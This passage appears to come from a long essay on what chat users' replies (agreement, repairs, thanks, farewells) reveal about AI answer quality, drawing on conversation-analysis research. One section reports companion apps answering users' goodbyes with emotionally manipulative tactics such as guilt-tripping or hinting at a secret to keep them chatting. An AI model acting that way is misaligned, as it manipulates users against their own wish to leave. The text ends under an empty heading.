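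Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctors to ask one of two questions after a patient had explained the main problem. One group asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other group said "something else" instead. Textbooks on medical interviewing recommended the "anything" version, according to a summary of the trial, *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*.

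Among patients with more than one concern on their list, 90 per cent said yes to "something else" and 53 per cent to "anything else". Asking about "something else" reduced unmet concerns by 78 per cent compared with the usual visits, while asking about "anything else" made no statistically significant difference. Some patients who said "no" may already have mentioned everything on their list, but there is no obvious reason this would be more common in one group, so the wording probably accounts for much of the gap. Patients didn't raise more unlisted concerns after either question, so "something else" doesn't seem to have led them to invent problems.

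A later British study makes the size of the effect less certain. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, including Heritage, recruited 21 family doctors and 320 patients. Some doctors asked about "any other concerns", some about "some other concerns", and the rest consulted as usual. The wording seemed to make no difference, but there was little room for improvement, because only nine of 252 patients reported leaving without raising a concern they had planned to discuss. In about half of the consultations without a scripted question, patients brought up further matters unprompted. Leydon and colleagues suggest that asking early may matter more than the choice of word. Their patients, health system and exact questions all differed from those in the American trial, so both results can be right.

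A question's form doesn't always put pressure on the person answering. In *On the perimeter of preference*, Heritage and Robinson (2026) collected 121 questions that were built for a "yes" but received a plain "no" within 300 milliseconds. These questions asked for information, used ordinary question grammar, and concerned facts about the world rather than anyone's behaviour. "Does this train stop in Reading?" would be an example. Heritage and Robinson conclude that the form of such questions doesn't make "no" harder to say, and that the pressure grows with the risk to the relationship. Because they selected only quick "no" answers, their collection can't show how often people answer this freely.

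### "Did that help?" and "Anything else?"

AI systems often end an answer with "Did that help?", which is phrased to favor a "yes" and concerns the quality of the system's own work. Users may feel less pressure to spare a program's feelings than a person's, but "yes" is still the easier reply because it takes one word and needs no follow-up. A "no" usually requires an explanation and commits the user to reading another answer.

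Agreement tends to be less informative than disagreement. Satisfied users will say that the answer helped, but so will some dissatisfied users who are in a hurry. A satisfied user has hardly any reason to write, "No, the cake was raw in the middle". People give easy replies that the question invites in many different circumstances, whereas an unexpected reply takes more effort and is more likely to have a specific cause.

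"Anything else?" is even less useful as a measure of satisfaction, because it tends to prompt a "no" and usually comes at the end. Stuart and colleagues (2018) cite research by Robinson and Heritage, who found that doctors commonly ask such questions near the end of a consultation and that patients understand them as a way of closing it. A user who replies "no, thanks" may only be accepting an offer to end the chat, like the callers who answered a pre-closing with "okay". The American patients' lists contradict the assumption that this reply means the user got everything they needed.

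Developers could have the system ask, "Is there something here that doesn't work for you?" If users behave like those patients, more of them would mention a problem. But complaining would then be the easy reply, and some users might make a trivial complaint just to cooperate. Developers would learn a little less from each complaint and more from "no, it's exactly what I needed." Nobody in these studies tried this with an AI system. A developer who rewords such a question should at least not compare the answers from before and after the change as if they measured the same thing.

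### Where the argument runs into trouble

Disagreeing takes effort, which makes an objection more informative but also stops many people from objecting at all. The exchange about the cook shows that even a disagreement both parties can sense may go unspoken. A log with few objections may come from satisfied users, or from users who didn't think objecting was worth the trouble.

The users who do object are probably unusual too. They may care more about the task, expect the system to do better on a second attempt, or know enough to notice the fault. Suppose an experienced baker spots the wrong quantities in a recipe and a beginner replies "great" to the same one. A developer comparing the two chats might wrongly conclude that the model is better at helping beginners. An objection can also be mistaken, however much effort the user puts into it. The user with the cake tin was right about the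 area, but someone equally determined could have insisted on scaling by the width.

Agreement is usually the easy reply, but Pomerantz found that disagreement is easier when people criticise themselves. If a friend says "I'm so stupid", the expected response is a prompt "no, you're not". People delay and soften agreement, and the friend may take even silence as agreement. Chat models apologise and find fault with their own work fairly often. When a model apologises for a confusing explanation, "no, it was fine" may be only courtesy, whereas "yes, I got lost at the second step" is worth reading closely. So a developer can't simply give more weight to negative words, and needs to consider whether the previous turn made the user's reply easy to give.

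### What survives in typed chat

Most of the evidence from timing disappears when people type. A log may record when each message arrived, but a gap of 700 milliseconds means nothing when the user has a page to read. During a gap of ten minutes, the user may have tested the answer, puzzled over it or done something unrelated.

Text also lacks tone of voice. In one of the calls Kendrick and Torreira studied, Emma told Margy that she would come down later than Margy had hoped. Margy was silent for a full second, said "well", paused again, and then said "okay" in a low, flat voice. Emma had evidently heard the reluctance, because she immediately asked whether the work had to be done now. If Margy had typed her reply, Emma would have seen only "well, okay", which many people would have read as consent.

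Even so, typed feedback keeps the words and their order. Users can still type "well" or "hmm", qualify their approval, and give reasons. A typed "hmm" may be a stronger sign of doubt than a spoken one, because the user chose to type it and could have deleted it before sending. This is an inference from how typing works, and the studies of speech can't confirm it.

Users can also put agreement before disagreement, as in "Great, but the baking time looks short". Schegloff described "yes, but" replies as a common form of disagreement in which the "yes" is a formality. Kendrick and Torreira found that the "yes" was rarely just a formality in the calls they studied. When a caller suggested Thursday evening, Leslie said yes to the day, then limited the time by adding that she would be in only until about half past seven.

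A "great" before a "but" may also be sincere about part of the answer. A user who writes "Great, but can you make it shorter?" may be happy with everything except the length. In "Great, but all the quantities are still wrong", however, it is hard to see what the "great" could refer to. Users can also partly approve without a "but". A user who writes "Much better. Could the second paragraph be less formal?" is saying that the new draft improves on the old one and pointing out what still needs work.

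A classifier that reads only the first word misses all such qualifications. When Emma invited Lottie to visit, Lottie answered "Okay well I" and began to list things she had to do. Kendrick and Torreira's first rule counted this as an acceptance because it contained "okay", and they needed a second round of coding to find the qualified acceptances. A negative first word can also mislead. "No, that's perfect" is praise if the model has just offered to change something, and "Yes" is a complaint if the model has asked whether any of the explanation was unclear. A classifier needs the rest of the message and the question before it to label these messages correctly.

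Some users approach a disagreement without agreeing or disagreeing at first. The user with the cake tin might have begun by asking, "Multiply everything by 1.25?" They could be checking that they had read the number correctly, or preparing to tell the model it was wrong.

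## What do requests to clarify, corrections and repeated questions reveal?

A question like "Multiply everything by 1.25?" is a repair, the conversation analysts' term for anything people do to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The classic account, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), uses "repair" rather than "correction" because the trouble need not be a mistake, as when a speaker is only searching for a name. Many mistakes also go unrepaired. In one recording, an Avon saleswoman recommended two perfumes with the words "which is the newest fragrances", and her customer just said "Uh huh".

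### Who points to the trouble and who mends it

One person may start a repair and another complete it, but usually the speaker does both within a sentence, as in "this year, I mean this quarter". When the listener starts the repair, the speaker still tends to complete it. In one group, Dan said that Al was there that day. After two seconds of silence, Roger asked, "He is?", and Dan changed his answer to "Well he was."

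Listeners often let speakers correct their own mistakes, even when they know what is wrong. In one example, three children were playing tag, and Steven, counting to ten, said "eleven" instead of "seven". Susan waited until he had finished and then repeated his last four numbers as a question. He made the same mistake again, and Nancy asked, "Eleven?" This time he corrected himself, and Susan said, "That's better."

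Some listeners object less directly. In another conversation, one speaker said it was about three o'clock. The other asked, "What time is it?" The first answered, "Three, isn't it?", and the second said they had thought it was earlier. The first speaker then changed the time to two. A program looking for objections would probably treat "What time is it?" as an ordinary request for information.

Schegloff and colleagues trace this pattern to the order in which people speak. Speakers have the first chance to correct themselves, because listeners normally wait until the turn is over and often a little longer. A listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to answer it, and people overwhelmingly just answer. When they do correct, they tend to hedge, partly because the other person may take the correction as disagreement. For example, when someone told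 everyone to listen to the pigeons, a friend said, "Quail, I think." After some thought, the first speaker insisted that it was a pigeon.

If users behave in the same way, the corrections in chat logs undercount the errors. For example, the model in the cake chat might write "your 25-inch tin", and the user, who knows it should say centimetres, might ask about the icing without correcting it. Users are more likely to mention an error that stops them from continuing, so a log may contain many complaints about code that crashed and few about a wrong date in an essay.

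However, users might correct machines more freely than people. Schegloff and colleagues noticed, from limited material, that adults often correct children, and they suggest that the same may apply to anyone who is still learning. Users who think of an AI system as a beginner may feel less need to hold back. People can also correct themselves just after finishing a sentence, for example by adding "not terracotta, terrazzo", but a chat model normally writes nothing more until the user does. Users therefore correct some mistakes that a human speaker would have corrected on their own.

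### From "What?" to "You mean the second one?"

When the listener starts a repair, the wording shows how much they have understood. Suppose a model tells a user to delete the old settings file. If the user replies "What?", the trouble could be anywhere in the message. "Which file?" narrows it to one phrase and shows that the user understood they should delete something. "The old settings file?" picks out the phrase by repeating it. "You mean the second one?" offers an interpretation that the model only has to confirm or reject.

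Schegloff and colleagues ranked these formats by how precisely they locate the trouble, and found that speakers move towards the more precise ones. In one conversation, someone mentioned a cousin who taught "there". The listener asked "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?" The last guess was wrong, because the speaker meant a place called Columbia, not the university in New York. But it was the most useful of the three questions, because the speaker could tell from it which Columbia the listener had in mind.

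This preference for precision also appears in other languages. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, examined relaxed conversation among family and friends in twelve languages on five continents, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of recordings, listeners started a repair 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. Three formats made up an average of 92 per cent of the cases in each language: an open "Huh?", a request for a particular detail, such as "Who?", and a proposed understanding, such as "She had a boy?"

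Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people choose the most specific request for repair they can. They estimate that listeners use an open request, such as "Huh?", in 39 per cent of repairs under good conditions, and in 76 to 78 per cent when there is noise, when two people talk at once, or when the listener is busy with something else. If an open request doesn't solve the problem, the next request is open only 17 per cent of the time. "Huh?" is the easiest thing for a listener to say, but it usually makes the speaker repeat everything, so Dingemanse and colleagues see an element of altruism in choosing a longer, more specific question.

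Repair is routine even in conversations that are going well, so a developer shouldn't take every instance in a log as a sign of failure. The wording of a repair request can also indicate how much the user understood. A user who asks "Which file?" has probably understood the rest of the answer, while one who types "What?" may not have been able to pinpoint the problem.

In the twelve languages, listeners used the open format in only 9 per cent of repairs when the trouble lay in an answer rather than a question. Dingemanse and colleagues suggest that this is because answers are easier to anticipate. Chat users are nearly always reacting to an answer, and they can reread it. They can't mishear typed text, so when they write "What?", confusion or disbelief is the more likely cause.

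People can use repair formats to express disbelief. *Other-initiated repair in English* (Kendrick, 2015) collected 278 possible cases of repair from nearly seven hours of British and American conversation and kept 227 as genuine. Speakers also used the same formats to joke, to show surprise, or to lead up to a dispreferred response such as a refusal. Kendrick excluded "really?" and "are you serious?" because people who say them imply that they have heard and understood, even if they doubt what they heard. In speech, people say "what" with a rising pitch when the whole turn is the problem, and with a falling pitch to ask what a word such as "that" refers to. In typed chat, a question mark does not reliably show this difference.

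### "No, I meant the city, not the state"

Sometimes nobody notices a misunderstanding until the reply reveals it. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) describes a press officer at a civil defence headquarters who asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. The engineer began pointing out shelters. She explained that she meant the roads, and the engineer said "Oh!" and started again. This is called third-position repair because her correction came third, after her question and the engineer's answer.

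Such repairs have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order. The speaker usually begins with "no". If the other person has just apologised or made an excuse, the speaker may accept it. The speaker then rejects the misunderstanding ("I don't mean the shelters") and repairs the original turn, often starting with "I mean".

Suppose a user asks a chat model how many people live in New York. The model answers "about 20 million", which is roughly the population of the state. The user could not have known the question was ambiguous to the model until it answered. The user replies, "No, I meant the city, not the state."

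The "no" looks like a denial, but the user isn't denying that 20 million people live in the state. Schegloff points out that speakers who begin in this way go on to rework their own earlier words, not the other person's. With "I meant the city", the user replaces the ambiguous part of the question. With "not the state", they identify the interpretation they are rejecting. (In the calls and meetings that Schegloff studied, the rejection usually came before the replacement.)

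The user has now shown that the answer missed, where it went wrong and what they wanted. With that information, which thanks would not have provided, a developer could rewrite the question as "How many people live in New York City?" and check a new answer against the census.

A user who replies "No, it's 25 million" is disputing a fact, and anyone can look it up and find that the user is wrong. But users are the best authority on what they meant, even if they occasionally change their minds and present a new request as the original one. Third-position repair, in which users clarify what they meant after a misunderstanding, is therefore strong evidence that an answer didn't meet the user's need, but weak evidence that anything in it was false.

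Users can also leave a misunderstanding uncorrected. Schegloff describes a telephone call in which Betty asked her sister Ann whether Ann's husband, Bud, hadn't gone golfing. Ann thought the question was about herself and complained that she couldn't go out in a boat for a long time. Betty said "Awww", and then asked "Bud wasn't playing golf?" as if for the first time. Schegloff notes that a speaker who doesn't correct a misunderstanding may seem to have accepted it. In a chat log, only the repeated question would have shown that Ann's first reply hadn't answered it.

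A user can even correct a misunderstanding without repeating anything. For *Performance without understanding* (2024), Pütz and Esposito told ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke". ChatGPT responded with sympathy about the violin. In one chat, they replied that they had meant the bottle. In another, they mentioned being left with small pieces of glass, and ChatGPT switched to advice about broken glass without acknowledging a mistake. Both replies reveal the same misunderstanding, but a program that searches for "no" or "I meant" would find only the first.

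### Repair in chat logs

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for repair and related behaviour in three sets of typed conversations. WildChat contains chats with OpenAI models that people could use free of charge if they shared their logs. Bing Chat comes from a large commercial service. In MultiWOZ, a person plays the part of the assistant. "Grounding" is the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other, and the researchers sorted the turns by what they do for it:

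- Advancing turns build on what has gone before. They include acknowledgements and follow-up requests such as "Can you make it longer?"
- Disambiguating turns reduce the risk of misunderstanding. A participant may ask for clarification or give more than the other asked for, which the researchers call overresponse.
- Addressing turns deal with a failure. The user corrects a misunderstanding (repair), puts the request in other words (reformulation), or leaves and starts again with the same request (restart).

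With AI systems, 18 per cent of users' turns were repairs and 5 per cent were reformulations. With human assistants, the figures were 3 and 4 per cent. Shaikh and colleagues link the difference to how few questions came from the models. Requests for clarification made up 2 per cent of the models' turns and 6 per cent of their users' turns. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. Evidently, the models tended to guess what users wanted, and users had to correct the wrong guesses. The researchers warn, however, that direct comparison is difficult because the tasks in the three collections differ.

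The 18 per cent figure is uncertain. Shaikh and colleagues also report that 10.7 per cent of WildChat sessions restarted a request from the previous half hour. They say this exceeds the rate of repair within a conversation, which is hard to reconcile with 18 per cent. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the labels. On 30 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, in *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, found weaker agreement between human and model labels in two other collections of dialogue, especially on whether someone was signalling trouble at all.

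Researchers also disagree about what should count as trouble, so two teams could count very different amounts of negative feedback in the same log. Shaikh and colleagues treat "Can you make it longer?" as a sign of progress. Liu and colleagues take a very similar request, to label the vertical axis of a plot, as implying that the first answer wasn't fully satisfactory. Either interpretation can be right, and even an ordinary follow-up question can expose a misunderstanding. In one of Schegloff's examples, a visitor asked a receptionist if she had a calendar, and she reached for the one on her desk. When he asked whether she had one that hung on the wall, she said, "Oh, you want one," realising that he had not meant to borrow hers.

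Repairs also tend to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn addressed a failure was 12 per cent at the start of a chat, but 30 per cent after another such turn. In Bing Chat it rose from 8 to 32 per cent. One failure may cause the next, because a failed explanation can itself need repair. In Kendrick's example, James, who was apparently being obscure for fun, asked his housemates when they would be ready. One asked, "Ready for what?" His answer, "To do the boost", led to "What boost", and his next explanation led to "What room". Or some requests may be difficult throughout. In either case, a developer who counts five repairs in one chat as five independent judgments will overstate the evidence.

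The length of a run may also depend on how the model responds to correction. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß tested this in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, using solvable and unsolvable mathematics questions. Some models almost completely resisted appropriate corrections, while others were easily swayed. A model that resists correction could receive several corrections for a mistake that a more flexible one would fix after the first.

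### When the answer is not to blame

A repair can result from a poor question. On a radio phone-in, a caller said he had developed a fear of driving over bridges. The host asked what he was afraid of, and the caller didn't know. The host then asked what kind of fear it was, and whether he was afraid of driving off the edge. Schegloff classes this as third-position repair, though the caller had done nothing wrong and the host had only improved the question.

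Shaikh and colleagues used chat logs to train a model to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user's next turn would advance the conversation, ask for clarification or address a failure. It scored a modest 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since the model wasn't given the answers, its predictions must have relied on something about the requests or about the kinds of request that the AI systems regularly handled badly. One request that it predicted would lead to trouble was, in full, "I need to remove a heart".

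Liu and colleagues scored the quality of users' requests in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare models. In LMSYS, requests that led to negative feedback were of slightly lower quality than randomly chosen ones, but there was no such difference in WildChat. Vague requests may therefore explain more of the complaints on some services than on others.

A vague request doesn't fully excuse a bad answer, however, since the model could have asked what the user meant. Shaikh and colleagues built a test from 1,740 real requests, most of which called for a clarifying or follow-up question. Models from 2024 and early 2025 asked one in only about 2 per cent of the cases that called for it. A small model did much better when the researchers told it to ask questions wherever their predictor predicted trouble, though the comparison slightly favours this method because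 similar predictors had chosen the test requests. A correction after a vague request can therefore still reveal that the model was at fault for guessing instead of asking.

Requests for clarification can also come from interest. After reading that the quantities depend on the tin's area, a user might ask, "What do you mean by scaling with the area?" They may have found the explanation unclear, or may have understood it and want to know more. Much of the early disagreement among Shaikh and colleagues' human annotators was over whether a question asked for clarification or followed up on an answer. An answer that introduces a new idea may get more such questions than a dull one.

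Most other turns of this kind also have more than one possible cause:

| User turn | What it locates | What could produce it besides a poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| "What?" | The last answer as a whole | Surprise or disbelief at a correct answer |
| "Which file?" | One reference in the answer | Careless reading, or a detail that only the user could know |
| "1.25?" | One word or number | A check before copying it down |
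| "You mean the second one?" | One reference, with the user's guess | Caution before an important step |
| "No, I meant the city, not the state" | The user's own earlier wording and the model's interpretation of it | An ambiguous question, or a change of mind |
| "No, it's 25 million" | A claim in the answer | A mistake by the user, or a test |
| The same question reworded | Usually nothing in particular | A vague first attempt, or a wish for another version |
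| The same question in a new chat | Nothing | A wish to compare answers, or a lost window |
| "Can you explain that part?" | One part of the answer | Interest |
| "Are you sure?" | The answer's truth, but no particular claim | A test, or a habit of checking |

"Are you sure?" is especially hard to interpret. Pütz and Esposito asked ChatGPT whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is. ChatGPT answered no, on the grounds that 97 times 101 is 9797, a different number. When they asked, "Are you sure?", it apologised and gave the right answer. When they asked whether it was now sure, it went back to the wrong one. They knew the answer all along and asked nearly the same question after a wrong answer and a right one, so a developer couldn't have told from the question alone which answer was right.

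Outside such tests, a user who asks "Are you sure?" may have real doubts or may already know that the answer is wrong. In the second case, the question gives the other party a chance to find the mistake, as Nancy's "Eleven?" does. Schegloff and colleagues note that people regularly use and understand repair as a first step towards disagreement. Between people, this is a considerate way to object. Whether users show AI systems the same consideration depends on whether they are polite to machines.

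## Are people polite to machines, and does politeness change how they rate them?

Between people, asking "Are you sure?" can be a tactful way to point out a mistake. In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues reported that people were polite to computers too, even though computers can't be embarrassed. If people are also polite to chat models, this affects the ratings that developers collect, because users usually rate an answer in the same window where they received it.

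### Rating a computer to its face

Students usually give a kinder opinion of a lesson to the teacher than to someone else. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people extend this courtesy to computers. In each of two experiments, 30 people did a task with a computer and then answered questions about its performance. Some answered on the same computer, some on a different but identical one, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than the other two groups did, and their ratings varied less. The computer used text in the first experiment and a voice in the second, with the same result.

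Heyselaar (2023) describes the text version in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, such as "Forty-three percent of American teenagers kiss on the first date", and then gave a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. It told every participant that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, although the questions had no correct answers. It also praised its own teaching, to make the polite response obvious. Participants then rated the session on 21 items, using adjectives such as "helpful", "competent" and "warm".

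Everyone saw the same facts and received the same marks, so the quality of the tutoring couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The designers also avoided anything that might make the machine seem human. It showed no faces and called itself "this computer" instead of "I".

Heyselaar takes the original results from a 1994 publication with ten Stanford students in each group. The combined rating averaged 5.6 among students who answered on the same computer and 4.5 among those who moved to another. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, a measure of the usual spread of ratings within a group. That is very large for such a small change in procedure, but with only ten people per group, chance can easily exaggerate an effect.

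The ratings also varied less on the same computer, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 per item instead of 2.5. Nass and his colleagues took this as a sign that people were being less honest. The smaller spread could be a bigger problem for a developer than the higher average. Better answers would still score higher than worse ones if courtesy added one point to every rating, but some of that difference may disappear if courtesy also pulls ratings together.

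Nass and his colleagues called their explanation Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. They argued that the human brain evolved when only living things behaved socially, so people respond automatically and unconsciously to anything that gives social cues. On this view, someone who knows that a computer has no feelings will still be polite to it, and years of experience with computers should make no difference.

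### What happened when others tried it

Heyselaar tested this prediction in 2022 by repeating the experiment with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, leaving out the group that answered on paper. One remaining group rated the computer on that same computer, and the other rated it on a different one. Both gave it an average rating of 5.7, and the spread of their ratings was also similar, at 2.2 for the first group and 2.1 for the second.

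The sample gave about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect a third the size of the original. The result is consistent with a small courtesy effect, of up to about a third of a standard deviation, but not with one close to the size reported in 1994.

Heyselaar offers an explanation under which the theory could still be partly right. People now expect computers to be connected, so the participants may have assumed that the first computer could see what they typed on the second, and so been polite on both. Both averages are close to the 5.6 of the original polite group, but students thirty years apart, in different countries, could give similar ratings for many other reasons.

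Doubts about the theory predate this replication. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, asked 25 people to do seven tasks on a handheld computer or smartphone. Participants listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of what politeness would produce. Their performance with the device explained their attitudes much better than its presence did. The study was small, but its result is encouraging for anyone who wants ratings to reflect how useful a product was to people.

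Other experiments compared machines with people directly. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants did more to defer to an interviewer or win them over when they believed the interviewer was human than when they believed it was a computer. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of everyday consideration for others, with a robot as the other party. Participants treated robots less considerately than people, even after the researchers adjusted the situation to suit a robot.

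Heyselaar concludes that CASA may apply only to new technology. In 1994, a computer that commented on its own teaching was a novelty even to students who used computers every day for email and word processing. If newness matters most, politeness to chat models should fade as people get used to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* is more favourable to the theory and predicts that CASA will hold for chatbots, partly because they are still new, but also because they give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If politeness depends on fluent, responsive language, it could last. Heyselaar's experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it used a familiar machine with few social cues, and none of these studies repeated Nass's design with a chat model.

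### Thanking first and rating afterwards

*Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* tested whether thanking a chatbot can make users think better of the answer they have just read. Developers usually assume the reverse, that users give thanks because a good answer satisfied them. In the experiment, a chat interface suggested an expression of gratitude, a simple acknowledgment, or nothing, depending on the condition. Users could send a suggested reply with a click. Participants who sent the suggested thanks reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort. They also became more willing to use chatbots frequently.

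The acknowledgment condition helps separate the effect of gratitude from the effect of simply replying. One possible explanation is that people who have just thanked someone look for a reason and decide that the help must have been good. It is less surprising that they credited the chatbot with effort, since that is a social judgment. Whether it followed instructions is closer to a question of fact, because a reader can compare the request with the answer. If thanks change even that judgment, they can affect the ratings that developers treat as most objective.

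The experiment doesn't show that spontaneous thanks have the same effect, because these users sent words that the interface suggested. If they were free to ignore the suggestion, those who already liked the answer may have been more likely to accept it. The effect could also run in both directions, with satisfied users thanking the system and then becoming a little more satisfied because they did.

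Even a modest effect of this kind would undermine a common way of checking whether thanks are informative, which is to test whether users who say thank you click "like" more often. Suppose 200 users receive identical answers and 100 of them say thank you out of habit. Of the 100 who don't, 50 click "like". If thanking raises the rate by ten percentage points, 60 of those who say thank you will click it. A developer who saw this difference might conclude that thanks indicate better answers, although the answers were identical and the act of thanking had caused the extra clicks.

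A company could also raise its ratings by adding a "Thank you!" button, without improving its answers. Ratings from people who had only read the conversation would avoid this effect, but those people wouldn't know whether the answers had been useful.

Praise can also help improve the answers that follow it. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked participants to express a particular emotion while working with ChatGPT to write a public response and deal with an ethical dilemma. ChatGPT's answers improved more when participants praised it than when they stayed neutral. Expressing anger also led to more improvement than staying neutral, but less than praise did.

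Users who notice this have a practical reason to praise a mediocre draft. The participants gave praise because the researchers had told them to, so their praise carried no information about the previous answer. A developer who found the same messages in a log might mistake them for approval of the first draft. A better second draft will seem to confirm that the praise came from a satisfied user.

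### How people word requests to a model

Few people are as polite to chat models as experiments from the 1990s might suggest. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 211,414 opening requests from the WildChat collection, sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the words that only deliver a request, such as "Could you please" in "Could you please translate this letter?", from what the user wanted, any background material and any role the user gave the model.

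For comparison, they divided up requests that Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had made to each other. People writing to a model used a smaller share of their words to deliver the request, and the wording they used was less varied. Many gave commands, such as "Write an article about jogging," but the difference remained when the researchers compared only conversational requests. They conclude that users are developing new ways of speaking to models rather than carrying over the norms of human conversation.

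The choice of comparison probably widens the gap, because an editor asking a stranger for unpaid help in public has more reason to be courteous than a customer giving an order. The researchers' category also includes plain phrases such as "I need", so it doesn't measure politeness alone.

Zhu and colleagues followed 2,092 people who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. In their first conversation, most sent a bare request or two. By the twentieth, many more combined background with several requests. Users also seemed to settle into habits, as each person's wording became more like that of their own previous request. This pattern was stronger in the real sequence than when the researchers shuffled each user's requests into random orders.

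An opening message comes before any answer, so a "please" in it can't be a comment on the answer's quality. Someone who begins every chat with "Hi, could you please" may well end every chat with "thank you so much" out of the same habit. This is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues analysed only opening messages. Their results also don't show whether users become more or less polite with experience.

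Politeness also changes within a conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users' "please" became much more common after the first message and later declined, whereas a person asking another for help usually says it at the start. The researchers suggest that users begin as if they were typing into a search engine, then start writing as they would to a person. Another possibility is that a second message often asks the model to fix something, and people add "please" when they ask for more work. Thanks typically came in the last message, as one would expect if people use them to end a conversation.

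*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hu and colleagues with 1,684 participants. The experiment found that politeness declined faster over a session when people talked to an AI system than when they talked to each other, and that human-like avatars slowed the decline. A developer who saw users become curter towards the end of long chats could therefore mistake fading courtesy for worsening answers, or think a new avatar had improved the answers when it had only kept users polite for longer.

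People say they are more polite to AI systems than their messages suggest. In an informal online survey by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, nearly half of respondents said they were often polite to AI systems, and about 16 per cent said they "just give orders" (*Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, Scientific American). Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in spring 2026. A language model classified 81.5 per cent as blunt and 5.6 per cent as polite.

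The two figures measure different things. Mollick's respondents chose to take part and reported their own behavior, and a person who says "please" once may still write a conversation that looks blunt overall. The classifier may also have made mistakes. Shao and colleagues checked each set of labels by hand on only ten conversations, and revised the instructions until the model got all ten right.

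People can also have several reasons for being polite. A user named Bos told Scientific American that he types "please" because it is "a good prompting practice" that shows the model a request is coming. He attributed his "thank you" to his upbringing in Michigan. Because his "please" is instrumental and his "thank you" is ritual, a developer couldn't tell from either whether he liked the answer.

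### Saying goodbye to a companion

If people keep the forms of human conversation anywhere, it should be with AI companions, which companies market as sources of friendship, romance or emotional support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three collections of conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl":

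| Collection | Conversations | Share with a farewell |
|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot, an early chatbot | 2,650 | 23.2% |
| Flourish, a companion app for well-being | 20,810 | 11.5% |
| A one-week study of loneliness, with daily 15-minute chats | 2,198 | 11.8% |

Most conversations therefore contained no goodbye that the search could recognise. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, appearing in more than half of the longest. De Freitas and colleagues see this as evidence that more engaged users are more likely to signal that they are leaving. But part of the increase may have occurred because the program searched the whole conversation, not just its end, and so had more chances to find a matching phrase in a long one. The program was, however, accurate in a hand check of a random sample.

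Either way, a farewell is some evidence of how long people have been talking, and perhaps of how involved they are, but it doesn't show that the last answer was good. A developer who treated goodbyes as approval would mostly reward whatever makes conversations longer.

Some companion apps also take advantage of a user's goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side of the chats. In response, 37 per cent of the replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at a secret. One reply was "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." In such replies, the farewell is treated as a pre-closing, and the app uses its last turn to try to keep the customer.

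In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased users' activity after they said goodbye by as much as fourteen times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. A product team might count the extra messages as a success, but some users were writing because the reply had annoyed them. The replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it to others.

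### What carries over from human conversation

Unlike telephone callers, chat users don't need to say "thank you" or "bye" to leave politely, because the model won't be offended or left waiting. At least three-quarters of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues searched had no recognisable farewell.

A missing thank-you therefore suggests much less in a chat than on the telephone, but one that does appear could in principle be more informative. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which includes examples from ChatGPT logs, offers limited support for this. It describes short thanks as a way of maintaining a relationship with the system that often appears "at the close of a successful exchange", but an exchange that ends with "thank you!!" is likely to look successful to any reader.

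A turn also isn't evaluative just because it is optional. When a polite form is optional, whether someone uses it depends more on the person. Bos says thank you because of how he grew up, while another user may never say it, however good the answers are. If one of two models has more users like Bos, it will receive more thanks. Comparing each user with their own past behaviour avoids part of this problem, though a regular user's habits may still change with the length of the chat or the kind of task.

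If people are as blunt with chat models as Shao and colleagues' figures suggest, they may also be more willing to tell a model it is wrong than to tell a person. But courtesy is only one reason people hold back objections.

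## Which user turns in real chat logs say something about the answer?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported in 2024 that chat users object in writing far more often than they praise. Much of the later work builds on their study of naturally occurring feedback. Other teams have since sorted user turns differently, by hand or with a language model, and got very different counts. Nearly all of these teams treat thanks as a sign of satisfaction.

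### Five kinds of reaction

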